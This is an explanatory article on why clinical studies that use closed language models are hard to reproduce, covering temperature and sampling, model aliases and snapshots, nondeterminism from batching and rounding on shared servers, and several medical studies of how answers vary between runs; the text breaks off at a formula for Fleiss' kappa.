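# Reproducing clinical research that used closed language models: temperature settings, model versions and delayed code

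## What has to stay the same for a study to be repeated

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Medical researchers test such models on tasks such as answering clinical questions, matching patients to trials and drafting notes. Many of the strongest models are closed, which means that their owners, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do not publish their weights. Weights are the numbers fixed in training that determine how a model responds. Without them, anyone who wants to use a closed model has to send requests to servers run by its owner or a partner.

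Readers of a published study expect that a second team could repeat it and see whether the result holds. When the study used a closed model, the second team cannot get a copy of that model. It can send the same prompt to the same API address and still get a different answer. Sometimes this happens by chance, sometimes because the company changed something, and quite often because the first team left out details of what it did.

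### One request, from script to score

Suppose a hospital researcher wants to know if a closed model can tell from a discharge note whether a patient is going home on a blood thinner. She has 200 notes, and two physicians have recorded the right answer for each. Her script puts instructions (answer yes, no or unclear) before the first note and sends both to the provider's API, the interface through which software submits requests and receives answers. The instructions and note together are the prompt. If a second team words the instructions differently, adds a worked example or cuts long notes off at a different point, it is giving the model a different prompt.

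The request can also include a system prompt, which gives standing instructions before the user's text. The request names a model and sets a maximum reply length, a temperature (a number that controls how much chance affects word choice) and, for models that reason at length before answering, an effort level that controls how much they reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five effort levels for that model, from low to max.

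The researcher has no control over what happens next. A router picks a server, safety filters may screen the text, and the model runs on whatever chips that server has, often in a batch with other customers' requests. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) sort the causes of varying output by the layer where they arise. Batching, numerical precision and routing belong to the serving layer, and they can slightly shift a model's probabilities before it picks its first word.

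Most such shifts are small, but some have not been. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models, which run on three kinds of hardware. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August, and a compiler fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), covers the API as well as the chat website, so research scripts were exposed too. A team that evaluated Sonnet 4 on 31 August may have measured the fault along with the model, and could not have detected this from the model's name.

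A more recent case is relevant to medical imaging. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 25 September 2026, three days after the release of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the company fixed a bug that had degraded both models' image understanding. The model names did not change, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

When the reply comes back to the hospital, the researcher's own code processes it. Suppose the model has written "Not today, but yes from Monday." A parser that searches for the word "yes" records this as a yes. A stricter one rejects it and may send the note again, giving the model a second try that is not reflected in the published accuracy. Jin, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Large Language Models for Medicine*, recommend asking for structured output, with the answer in a labelled field, so that software can read it easily. The scoring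 rule also affects the result, since somebody has to decide whether "unclear" counts as wrong. Two teams with identical replies can therefore report different accuracies, and readers need the code to find out why.

### How chance enters the choice of words

Models work in tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step the model assigns a raw score, z, to every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

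p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here p_i is the probability of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The decoder, the part of the software that picks the token, draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

In a simplified example, a model reads a discharge note that says "warfarin on hold, restart Monday" and chooses among only three tokens: "yes" with a score of 2, "unclear" with 1 and "no" with 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the temperature doubles every score before the exponential is taken, which widens the gaps between the scores and makes "yes" more probable.

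| Temperature | "yes" (score 2) | "unclear" (score 1) | "no" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | about 0 |

(Rounding keeps some rows from adding up to exactly 1.)

If the researcher sends this note 100 times, she should expect "yes" about 67 times at T = 1 and about 87 times at T = 0.5. The model's scores are the same at both temperatures, with "yes" scoring highest.

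The ratio between the first two probabilities is exp(1/T): about 2.7 at T = 1, 7.4 at T = 0.5 and 22,000 at T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit and the top token's probability approaches 1. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the highest-scoring token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) gives the usual temperature range as 0 to 2, with zero meaning greedy decoding in practice.

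Longer replies compound the effect, because the model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already generated. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.67 at every step of a 20-token explanation, a run has about 3 chances in 10,000 of choosing that token every time. With a probability of 0.87, the chance is about 6 in 100. Real models often give the most likely token a much higher probability than this, so their replies repeat more often than in this example, but one early divergence can still change the rest of an explanation and sometimes the final answer.

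Two other settings, top-k and top-p, also affect which token is drawn. Top-k discards all but the k highest-scoring tokens, and top-p keeps just enough of the highest-scoring tokens to reach a chosen total probability. With k = 2 in the example, "no" is discarded and the probability of "yes" rises from 0.67 to 0.73 at the same temperature. A paper that reports the temperature but omits these settings does not fully describe how tokens were drawn.

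The randomness comes from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, a run therefore repeats exactly if the weights, the input text, the decoding procedure, the numerical environment and the state of the generator are all fixed. A researcher who runs a model on her own machine can come close to fixing them all. On a company's service, setting a seed usually doesn't remove the variation that comes from the serving layer.

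Closed models can return different answers to identical requests even at temperature zero, a behaviour known as nondeterminism. Greedy decoding, which is used at that setting, needs no random draw, so *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) is arithmetically right to describe temperature zero as deterministic selection. In 2024, Jin and colleagues told medical researchers to start there "to get deterministic results for reproducibility", which overstated what the setting does for closed models.

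### Which model answered

Both teams must also use the same version of the model, and a product name is not enough to identify it. "GPT-4o", for instance, has covered several versions. A snapshot is one fixed version, usually dated, that a script can request by its full identifier. An alias is a general name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page shows the alias gpt-4o pointing to gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and lists two other snapshots, from May and November 2024. A reader who knows only that a study used "gpt-4o" might wrongly assume that the alias pointed to the newest snapshot, from November.

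Some aliases often switch to a new model snapshot. OpenAI's chat-latest, for example, follows the model used on the ChatGPT website, and OpenAI changed its snapshot on 6 August and 7 October 2026. The same script run in September and November would have tested two different models.

A model's name does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the snapshot claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is a snapshot. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its identifiers with that generation. It promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an identifier, but makes no such promise about the request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic around the model, and warns that updates to these can produce minor differences in behaviour. A full identifier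 therefore fixes the most important component, but others can still change. It also stops working once the company retires the model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page sets a minimum notice of six months for generally available models, barring safety or compliance concerns.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) states that reporting a model's approximate version and the run date is useful, but mainly because these details show readers when not to assume that the model still behaves as the original study describes.

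Studies run through a chat website are harder to repeat. Physicians type cases into ChatGPT or claude.ai by hand, the site usually offers no temperature setting, and the company adds its own system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the company periodically updates the prompt for its website and apps, and these updates do not apply to the API. For current models it publishes only the version used in some chats with web search off. Other chats, including those with search on, use unpublished versions. When the prompt is unpublished, the first team never sees the full input, so a second team cannot reconstruct it. Jin and colleagues advise against using web applications during development, partly because these applications allow so little control. Testing them can still be worthwhile, since many patients will only ever use the model in that form. Authors should present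 the results as describing the product during the weeks when it was tested.

### Three kinds of reproducibility

Whether any of this spoils a study depends on what "repeating" it means. McDermott, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducibility in machine learning for health research*, separate three tests that a medical machine-learning result should pass. (Their first version, McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health*, called all three "replicability", and other authors still mix the two words.)

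Technical reproducibility means getting the reported results again from the same code, data and model. In the blood-thinner study, a second team would run the script on the same 200 notes and get the same 181 correct answers and the same 19 mistakes.

Statistical reproducibility means getting statistically equivalent results from new samples or new runs. The second team might draw another 200 notes from the same hospital, or send the original notes ten more times. Individual answers may change as long as overall accuracy changes no more than chance would explain. Researchers need to choose beforehand how much change to allow. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) suggests, as one option, two standard deviations around the original mean. If the first team's runs averaged 90% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a repeat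 that averaged between 88% and 92% would pass. If the first team ran its script only once, it has no standard deviation to report, so the second team can't calculate this range.

Conceptual reproducibility means finding that a study's claim holds in a new but comparable setting. The new setting could be a hospital where doctors write their notes in a different style, or the same task given to a different language model.

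Medical machine learning papers did poorly on these tests even before closed models arrived. McDermott and colleagues reviewed 511 conference papers from 2017 to 2019. About 21% of the health papers released their code and about 55% used public data, compared with 48% and more than 90% in natural language processing. Only 23% of the health papers tested their claim on more than one dataset, compared with 80% in computer vision. Health papers reported the variance of their results more often than papers in the other fields, but only 44% did so. McDermott and colleagues add that released code may fail to run, or may run without reproducing the published numbers.

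Researchers could, at least in principle, have closed those gaps themselves. A team that had trained its own model could archive it and share it years later, but a team that tested a closed model can't, because the provider alone decides whether that model remains available. Closed models therefore directly threaten technical reproducibility, the kind that requires the same model.

Statistical and conceptual reproducibility are damaged less directly. Statistical reproducibility is possible until the snapshot is retired, as long as the service around it stays much the same, because a second team can still collect new runs. Conceptual reproducibility doesn't require the original model, so another hospital can always test the claim with whatever model it has.

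Wu, Wu and Sun (2026), in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, doubt that broad generality is always achievable or even necessary, because a model can be useful for only one group of patients. They still treat technical reproducibility as the prerequisite for studying the rest, and the blood-thinner example shows why. Suppose a second hospital uses a newer model and gets 80% where the first reported 90%. The second hospital's notes may be harder, the newer model may be worse at this task, or the first figure may have come from a lucky run. The obvious check is to run the old model on the new notes, but this is impossible once the provider has withdrawn that model.

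## Clinical agents tested repeatedly at temperature zero

As long as a provider still offers a model, a second team can send it the same requests as the first team. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such a repeat works for clinical agents, which are language models that read and write in patient records as well as answer questions. The researchers ran two small open-weight models, whose weights are public, on their own computer, so no company could have changed anything between runs.

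The 1,000 main runs used temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7. Only a side experiment used temperature zero, but it matters more for closed models. Identical requests in that experiment got different answers when the server was also handling other requests.

### Five runs of the same task

The tasks came from MedAgentBench, a benchmark that Jiang and colleagues published in 2025. It has 300 tasks in ten families and a simulated hospital record system, which the agent reads from and writes to by sending text requests. In five of the families, the agent may have to write to the system, for example to record an observation, place a referral, or order magnesium if the patient's last level was recent and low. Bellibatlu and colleagues took the first ten tasks from each of these five families and gave all 50 to Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, running each task five times at each temperature.

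MedAgentBench specifies temperature zero and a single attempt per task. Bellibatlu and colleagues chose a nonzero temperature because five runs with greedy decoding would have produced identical output on their machine.

They then compared the orders themselves, which the benchmark's pass/fail score does not do. Two runs agreed only if they sent the same content to the same address on the record server. They also used a narrower measure that covered only clinical content, such as codes, recorded values and doses, and excluded timestamps and labels. The table shows the number of tasks in which the five runs disagreed, out of those in which the model placed at least one order.

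| | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any order (of 50) | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Set of orders differed | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order on some runs, none on others | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Orders sent to different addresses | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Different code, value or dose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Pass/fail verdict changed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |
| Share of run pairs that differed | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.78 |

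The last row, the share of pairs of runs that differ, is the easiest to compare with other studies because adding runs does not in itself increase it. The number of tasks that differed at least once can rise but not fall as researchers add runs. Five runs make ten pairs, so if four runs agree and one differs from them, four of the ten pairs differ and the share is 0.4.

Some of the differences in Llama's orders would matter to a patient. In one task, Llama recorded a blood pressure of 118/77 under the code for systolic pressure in one run. In a second run it recorded 118 under the code for diastolic pressure, and in a third it recorded 77 under that code. In another task, Llama ordered a gram of magnesium in one run and filed an observation instead in another.

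Other differences were mechanical. The models sometimes sent an order to the record server's general address and sometimes to the specific address for that type of order. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same order to both, the server created it at the specific address and rejected it at the general one. An agent in MedAgentBench never receives this rejection because the benchmark does not forward writes to the server. It checks that the text is well formed and reports success.

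The benchmark's score did not reflect many of these differences. In 22 of Llama's 43 tasks at 0.7, the verdict was the same on all five runs although the orders were not. For Qwen at 0.7, this happened in all ten tasks with differing orders. Across both models and temperatures, 38 tasks had the same verdict on every run despite differing orders. The model failed every run in 36 of them. In the other two, it passed every run, and its orders differed only in the label attached to the same procedure code.

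The experiment shows weak agents failing in varying ways. Average pass rates ran from 18% to 31%, and both models used weights compressed to four bits, which reduces their precision somewhat. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reran Qwen at temperature 0.7 with eight-bit weights, results on the same ten tasks still varied, but the errors changed from misaddressed orders to missing ones. They acknowledge that a frontier model might not behave this way at all.

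The effect of temperature is also less certain than it appears from the table. Llama placed orders in twice as many tasks at 0.7, which gave it more chances to be inconsistent. Among the 20 tasks where it placed orders at both temperatures, ten became inconsistent at the higher one and none became consistent. But the tasks come from only five families, and those within a family resemble each other. When Bellibatlu and colleagues counted families instead of tasks, there were too few for a significant result.

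### Temperature zero on a shared server

Before the main runs, Bellibatlu and colleagues checked how much their equipment's output varied by itself. They wrote three clinical prompts, one asking for a treatment choice, one for the most urgent action in a deteriorating patient, and one for a single laboratory value from a note. They sent each prompt to each model 20 times at temperature zero with a fixed seed, and 20 times without one, making twelve combinations, which they call cells. When requests ran one at a time, every cell returned the same text all 20 times.

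They then repeated the twelve cells while the server was also processing one to three other requests of varying length. Four cells now returned more than one text. Qwen gave three versions of its reply about the urgent action with the seed and three without. Llama gave two versions of its treatment reply with the seed and three without. Neither model changed the laboratory value. Each prompt was run both with and without a seed, so the four cells represent two of the six combinations of model and prompt.

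Qwen's three replies recommended the same action but differed in wording and in the kind of shock they gave as the cause of the patient's condition. Scoring only the action would have shown no variation, though scoring the diagnosis might have. The prompts did not ask for orders in a record system, so the experiment does not show whether an agent's orders would vary between runs at temperature zero.

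In *Non-determinism of "deterministic" LLM settings* (2024), Atil and colleagues had already measured the same problem in several models under settings meant to be deterministic. Messina and Scotta summarise the results in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (2026): accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs on the same input, and the replies often differed in wording. However, when Atil and colleagues ran a model on their own hardware without speed optimisations, its replies were identical between runs, as were those of Bellibatlu and colleagues' models when requests came one at a time.

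### How a rounding error becomes a different reply

The explanation starts with ordinary addition. Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the 64-bit format that many programming languages use by default:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

In the first line, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004 because neither number has an exact binary form, and the error remains after the next addition. In the second line, 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.5, and the final sum rounds to 0.6.

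Language models commonly run in number formats such as bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, so rounding errors can be far larger than one in the sixteenth decimal place. With three digits, adding 1000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1000, because 1004 rounds back to 1000 both times. Adding the two fours first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010.

To score each possible next token, a model adds up long lists of products. A graphics processor (GPU) divides this work among many cores, which run small programs called kernels. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the kernels that compute a model's output normally combine their partial sums in a set order. When He repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, every result matched to the last bit. He's account disputes a common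 explanation for why outputs vary at temperature zero, which is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the additions happen in that order.

On this account, the order of addition changes with the number of requests in the batch. In a large batch, each core can compute the whole sum for one request. In a small batch this would leave cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum across several cores and then adds the partial results. Either method gives identical results each time if the batch stays the same, but the two methods round at different points. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, which a customer cannot see or control.

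The side experiment on clinical prompts fits this account well. The replies varied only when requests arrived together, although the GPU also worked in parallel when they arrived one at a time.

The rounding usually makes no difference to the text. In the discharge note example, "yes" led "unclear" by a full point, too much for a small rounding error to overturn. But suppose that on another note "yes" scores 1.51 and "unclear" 1.50. If rounding lowers the score for "yes" by 0.02, "unclear" scores higher and greedy decoding picks it. The rest of the reply can then differ too, just as it can after a random draw.

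Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to say Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight wrote "New York City". That split alone would produce only two versions, so the others must have come from later points where the most likely tokens were also nearly tied.

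Such differences can grow larger in reasoning models because their outputs are long. Yuan and colleagues report in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that small rounding differences early in the reasoning can lead to different chains of thought and affect accuracy. They changed greedy outputs by altering the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version. A provider that moves a model to newer chips can therefore change some replies even if the weights stay the same.

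### How far the probabilities move

Comparing replies reveals only shifts in token probabilities that were large enough to change a word. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026) measured the probabilities directly. They ran four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of GPU, three from NVIDIA and one from Huawei. They took test questions from a general-knowledge benchmark and batched each with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other questions. They ran each configuration 50 times and compared the probabilities only up to the point where the replies first differed, so that every comparison involved the same preceding text.

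Fu and colleagues examined the probabilities of the ten leading tokens at each step over 50 runs. For about 90% of these probabilities, the highest and lowest values were less than 0.01% apart. That figure makes the output look more stable than it was, because most of those tokens had almost no chance of being selected. Among tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, the variation was substantial. It was similar for all four models and all four GPUs, and it grew with batch size.

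The softmax formula explains the pattern. At a temperature of 1, a small change in a token's score, Δz, changes its probability p by roughly

Δp ≈ p(1 − p) Δz

For a token with a probability of 0.5, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25, so a score change of 0.02 moves the probability by 0.005. For a token at 0.99, the factor is about 0.01, and the same change moves the probability by 0.0002. Fu and colleagues found that the scores themselves varied about equally at all probability levels, as this explanation requires.

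A study that asks for one word is therefore at less risk than one that asks for a page of reasoning. The risk also varies within a study. In the blood-thinner example, it would be highest for ambiguous notes, where the model gives two answers similar probabilities. These may well be the notes that interest physicians most.

Researchers may be able to find such cases without repeating every request. Fu and colleagues suggest estimating the risk from the token probabilities of a single run. Some closed models provide these probabilities. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference describes an option that returns the log probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though not every model supports every option. A researcher could use it to flag notes on which the two most likely answers had nearly equal probabilities and resend only those.

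Messina and Scotta propose a single number for the whole effect. They define a system's background temperature as the temperature at which an ideal, noise-free system would vary as much as the real system does when set to zero. Different server conditions produce different amounts of variation, so the definition takes the average:

T_bg = E_I [T_n(I)]

Here I stands for the server conditions, such as load, batch size and hardware. T_n(I) is the equivalent temperature under those conditions, and E_I is the average over all of them.

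Messina and Scotta estimated the effective temperature of OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano when its temperature is set to zero. They sent the model 200 questions 100 times each, cut the answers off at 32 tokens, and recorded the fraction of answers to each question that matched the most common one. They then ran a small open model, SmolLM3-3B, at a range of known temperatures to find which produced the most similar fractions. The best match was 0.05. Using Llama-3.2-3B instead gave 0.10, and they report the average, 0.075. They also tested three other closed models on 30 questions each and estimated 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.015 for Grok 3 mini and zero for Claude Sonnet 4, which gave the same answer to each question all 100 times.

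Even a temperature as low as 0.05 can affect which token the decoder picks when two are nearly tied. If only two tokens compete and one leads by 0.05 in logit score, the decoder will pick the other about 27% of the time, but almost never if the lead is 1.

These estimates are rough, because the two yardsticks gave estimates that differed by a factor of two for the same model, and the 32-token cut-off hides any later variation. In the Feynman test, all 1,000 replies were still identical at that point, so their estimated background temperature would have been zero. The zero for Claude Sonnet 4 therefore shows that its short answers were stable, but longer ones could still vary.

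### Removing the variation, and what it costs

Batch-invariant kernels avoid this variation by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant versions of the three operations in which a model sums long lists of numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones).

Attention was the hardest to replace, because sums over a long text are slow unless several cores share them. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 numbers into four pieces of 250 when four cores are free, and into a different number of pieces when the system is busier. The new kernel always uses the same piece size, for example 256, with the remaining 232 numbers in a last piece, so the cuts fall in the same places each time. With all three replacements, the 1,000 Feynman replies were identical.

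The rewritten kernels are slower because they cannot switch to the fastest method for each batch. In a test that generated 1,000 short replies with an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, the standard software took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software.

Other developers soon reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on a server. The deterministic mode was on average 34% slower than normal mode with the two faster of its three attention kernels. In the hardest test, 50 trials in normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode produced the same output every time.

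At its release, the SGLang mode did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, a common design in which only part of the network processes each token. LMSYS had confirmed it only for models running on one or two GPUs. Even with batch invariance, changing the GPU or software version can alter the rounding.

A hospital that runs an open model itself can switch such a mode on. Customers of a closed model depend on the provider, and the documentation of five large providers contains no firm guarantee:

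- Anthropic warns in its API reference that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at a temperature of 0.0. The reference lists no seed setting.
- OpenAI's reference describes its seed as a best effort, says that "determinism is not guaranteed" and now marks the setting as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop relying on it.
- Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* page also promises only a best effort when the customer fixes the seed.
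- Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through its Azure service, writes that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the server configuration match, and that requests allowing longer replies are generally less deterministic.
- Cohere comes closest to a promise. Its guide to predictable outputs states that a temperature of zero "will always yield the same output". But Cohere's API reference contradicts this for seeded requests, where it says that determinism "cannot be totally guaranteed", and the guide itself warns that model updates may invalidate a seed.

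### Why a fixed seed does not close the gap

At temperature zero the decoder draws no random numbers, so setting a seed has no effect. The rounding errors arise earlier, when the model computes its scores.

At higher temperatures, a seed helps but doesn't guarantee the same output. A decoder can draw a token by dividing the range from 0 to 1 among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities, then picking the token whose part of the range contains a random number. In the discharge-note example at a temperature of 1, "yes" takes the range from 0 to 0.6652 and "unclear" takes the next part. If the seed produces 0.6650, the decoder picks "yes". If a different batch size then lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.6648, the same seed still produces 0.6650, but the decoder picks "unclear".

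OpenAI introduced its seed setting in November 2023, along with a system fingerprint, a code in each reply that identifies the combination of weights, infrastructure and settings that produced it. Researchers could expect mostly identical outputs from two runs if the fingerprint stayed the same, while a different fingerprint meant that something on OpenAI's side might have changed.

In OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), five requests for a short news item about Mars, all at temperature zero with the same seed and fingerprint, produced four different texts. OpenAI concluded that the seed made results much more consistent, because five earlier requests without a seed had differed more. But those earlier requests had used a temperature of 0.7, so the lower temperature alone could explain the improvement.

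OpenAI has since deprecated both the seed and the fingerprint. Researchers who saved fingerprints in earlier studies can still use them to check whether the server configuration changed during their runs, but new studies should not count on having them.

Even a seed that worked perfectly would leave a statistical problem, because every run would use the same random numbers. Bellibatlu and colleagues write of agents that a fixed seed turns five runs into "one draw repeated". If the hospital researcher sends the warfarin note five times at a temperature of 1 with the same seed and gets "yes" each time, the model will look more consistent than it is. With a probability of 0.67 for "yes", five independent draws would all be "yes" only about 13% of the time.

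The same mistake can distort a whole study. If five seeded runs on the 200 notes each give the same 181 correct answers, their standard deviation is zero. A second team that accepted any result within two standard deviations of the mean as a replication would have to get exactly 181, although the first team never measured how much its result varies.

Repeating a run with the same seed is still useful for checking technical reproducibility. To measure variation, a team needs a different seed for each run and should record all of them. LMSYS's deterministic mode supports both uses on a team's own server. It accepts a seed with each request, and because its arithmetic doesn't depend on how requests are batched, the same prompt and seed give the same reply even at temperatures above zero. Another team with the same setup could then reproduce each run exactly, and the differences between runs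 would still show how much the model varies.

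## Biomedical text tasks run at different temperatures, and models that no longer accept the setting

A closed model's answers can vary even at temperature zero, because rounding on a shared server depends on what else the server is processing. Medical researchers have also tested higher temperatures. How much harm these do depends heavily on the task, and on whether a study measures how often the model is right or how often it gives the same answer when asked again. Researchers can no longer run such tests on the newest Claude models, because Anthropic has removed the temperature setting.

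### Nine temperatures on the same abstracts

Windisch, Dennstädt and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Temperature on Extracting Information From Clinical Trial Publications*, tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on two tasks at nine temperatures from 0 to 2. In the first, the models read the abstracts of 996 randomised trials and had to return the number of people randomised as a single integer. Two physicians had independently determined the correct number for each trial. In the second, the models read 900 abstracts and had to say whether each reported a randomised trial and whether it was about cancer. The group named the model snapshots it used and capped replies at ten tokens.

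The table gives GPT-4o's results on the first job. The last column, the product of the two before it, is the share of all abstracts for which the model returned a usable and nearly exact number.

| Temperature | Usable replies | Of these, within 1% of the right number | Usable and within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 94.1% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 98.8% | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| 1.5 | 98.7% | 93.4% | 92.2% |
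| 1.75 | 95.6% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 2 | 89.2% | 95.3% | 85.0% |

Temperatures up to 1.5 had almost no effect. Above that, more replies were gibberish, but the usable ones were as accurate as before or slightly more accurate. Windisch and colleagues suspect that harder abstracts were more likely to produce gibberish and so were left out of the accuracy figure. A paper that reported only the third column would make a temperature of 2 look like the best choice.

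In the second task, the choice of model affected accuracy far more than the temperature did. Across all nine temperatures, GPT-4o recognised randomised trials with 95.7% to 96.1% accuracy, and GPT-4o mini with 91.1% to 92.0%.

The softmax formula can account for the sudden drop. When an abstract states the number of patients, the right token scores far above every other, so a moderate rise in temperature changes little. At higher temperatures, the small probabilities of the many wrong tokens add up. Suppose the right token scores 25 points higher than each of 100,000 others. At a temperature of 1, the chance of drawing a wrong token is about one in 700,000. At 1.5 it is 0.6%, at 1.75 it is 6%, and at 2 it is 27%.

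Some of the failures also depended on the parser. One reply began with the number 849 and continued with fragments of several languages. The group's software rejected it because it could not convert the whole reply into an integer, but a parser that took the first number would have accepted it. The group released the raw replies as a dataset, *Performance of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o for medical text mining tasks* (2025), so readers can test other parsers on them.

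An earlier study found similar results using the records of 1,283 emergency patients at Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and temperatures from 0.2 to 1. GPT-4's accuracy in predicting deaths in hospital stayed between 80% and 83%. GPT-3.5 got worse at ranking patients by their risk of death, with its area under the curve (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) falling from 0.687 to 0.616. Stable scores could still be low, since no model assigned the complete diagnosis code correctly in more than 17% of cases.

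### Four emergency patients, 10,000 replies

The same snapshot of GPT-4o was much more sensitive to temperature when making diagnoses. In *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*, Jarrett, Hill and colleagues (2025) used four cases from a training curriculum behind a login, so that the model was unlikely to have seen them. GPT-4o had to name exactly three diagnoses, with the most likely first. The researchers submitted each case 250 times at each of five temperatures from 0 to 1, with and without the physical examination findings.

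With those findings included, the first diagnosis was right every time at temperature zero and 89.4% of the time at 1. Most of the fall came from one patient, an 81-year-old woman with an infected bile duct, for whom accuracy dropped to 70.4%. For a man with carbon monoxide poisoning, it stayed at 100%. Across its replies to a case, the model offered an average of 4.5 different diagnoses at zero and 26.25 at 1. Each reply lists only three, so some lists differed even at zero.

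These results favour temperature zero partly because of the choice of cases. At temperature zero, the model gives its most probable diagnosis nearly every time, even when that diagnosis has a probability of only 70%. If the right diagnosis comes second with 30%, temperature zero therefore misses it nearly every time, while a temperature of 1 would find it in about three runs out of ten. With examination findings, the right diagnosis was the most probable one for all four patients. Temperature zero might have done worse on four others. The 250 repetitions describe GPT-4o's behaviour on these patients very precisely, but the study covers only four patients, and Jarrett and colleagues call it a pilot.

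### Two runs that both score 80%

Two runs of a model can have the same accuracy but get different cases wrong. If a model scores 80% on the same 100 cases twice, it makes 20 errors in each run. Those errors could be on the same 20 cases both times, but if there is no overlap, the runs differ in correctness on 40 cases. The two scores would be the same either way.

Two imaginary models show how far apart accuracy and consistency can be.

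| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer | 100% on 80 cases, 0% on 20 | 80% on every case |
| Expected score | 80% | 80% |
| Cases expected to differ in correctness between two runs | 0 | 32 |
| Standard deviation of the score between runs | 0 | 4 points |
| Expected score if the majority of five runs counts | 80% | 94% |

If each run has probability p of answering a case correctly, two independent runs differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p). The figure of 32 comes from setting p to 0.8, which gives 0.32.

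A large test set makes this harder to notice. With 1,000 cases, model B's score would have a standard deviation of only 1.3 points between runs, although about 320 cases would change from right to wrong or back. So the flat scores in the 2024 study of trial abstracts don't show that the replies stayed the same. Windisch and colleagues report no repeated runs at any one temperature. Replies can also change without affecting the count of right and wrong answers, as the clinical agents' orders did.

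The use determines which of the two properties matters. Someone extracting sample sizes from 10,000 abstracts can accept model B, especially with a majority vote, but a physician who asks once about one patient has only one sampled answer to rely on.

### How to measure agreement

The group in Winterthur has since studied repeated runs. *Is one run enough?* (2026), in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, examines how well flagship models reproduce their answers across temperature and reasoning settings. In a second paper, *Show Your Work* (2026), Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues sent every request three times to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 at the default temperature of 1. The models classified 200 abstracts of cancer trials by whether patients with localised disease, metastatic disease, both or neither could enrol, with "unclear" as a further option.

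The paper measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

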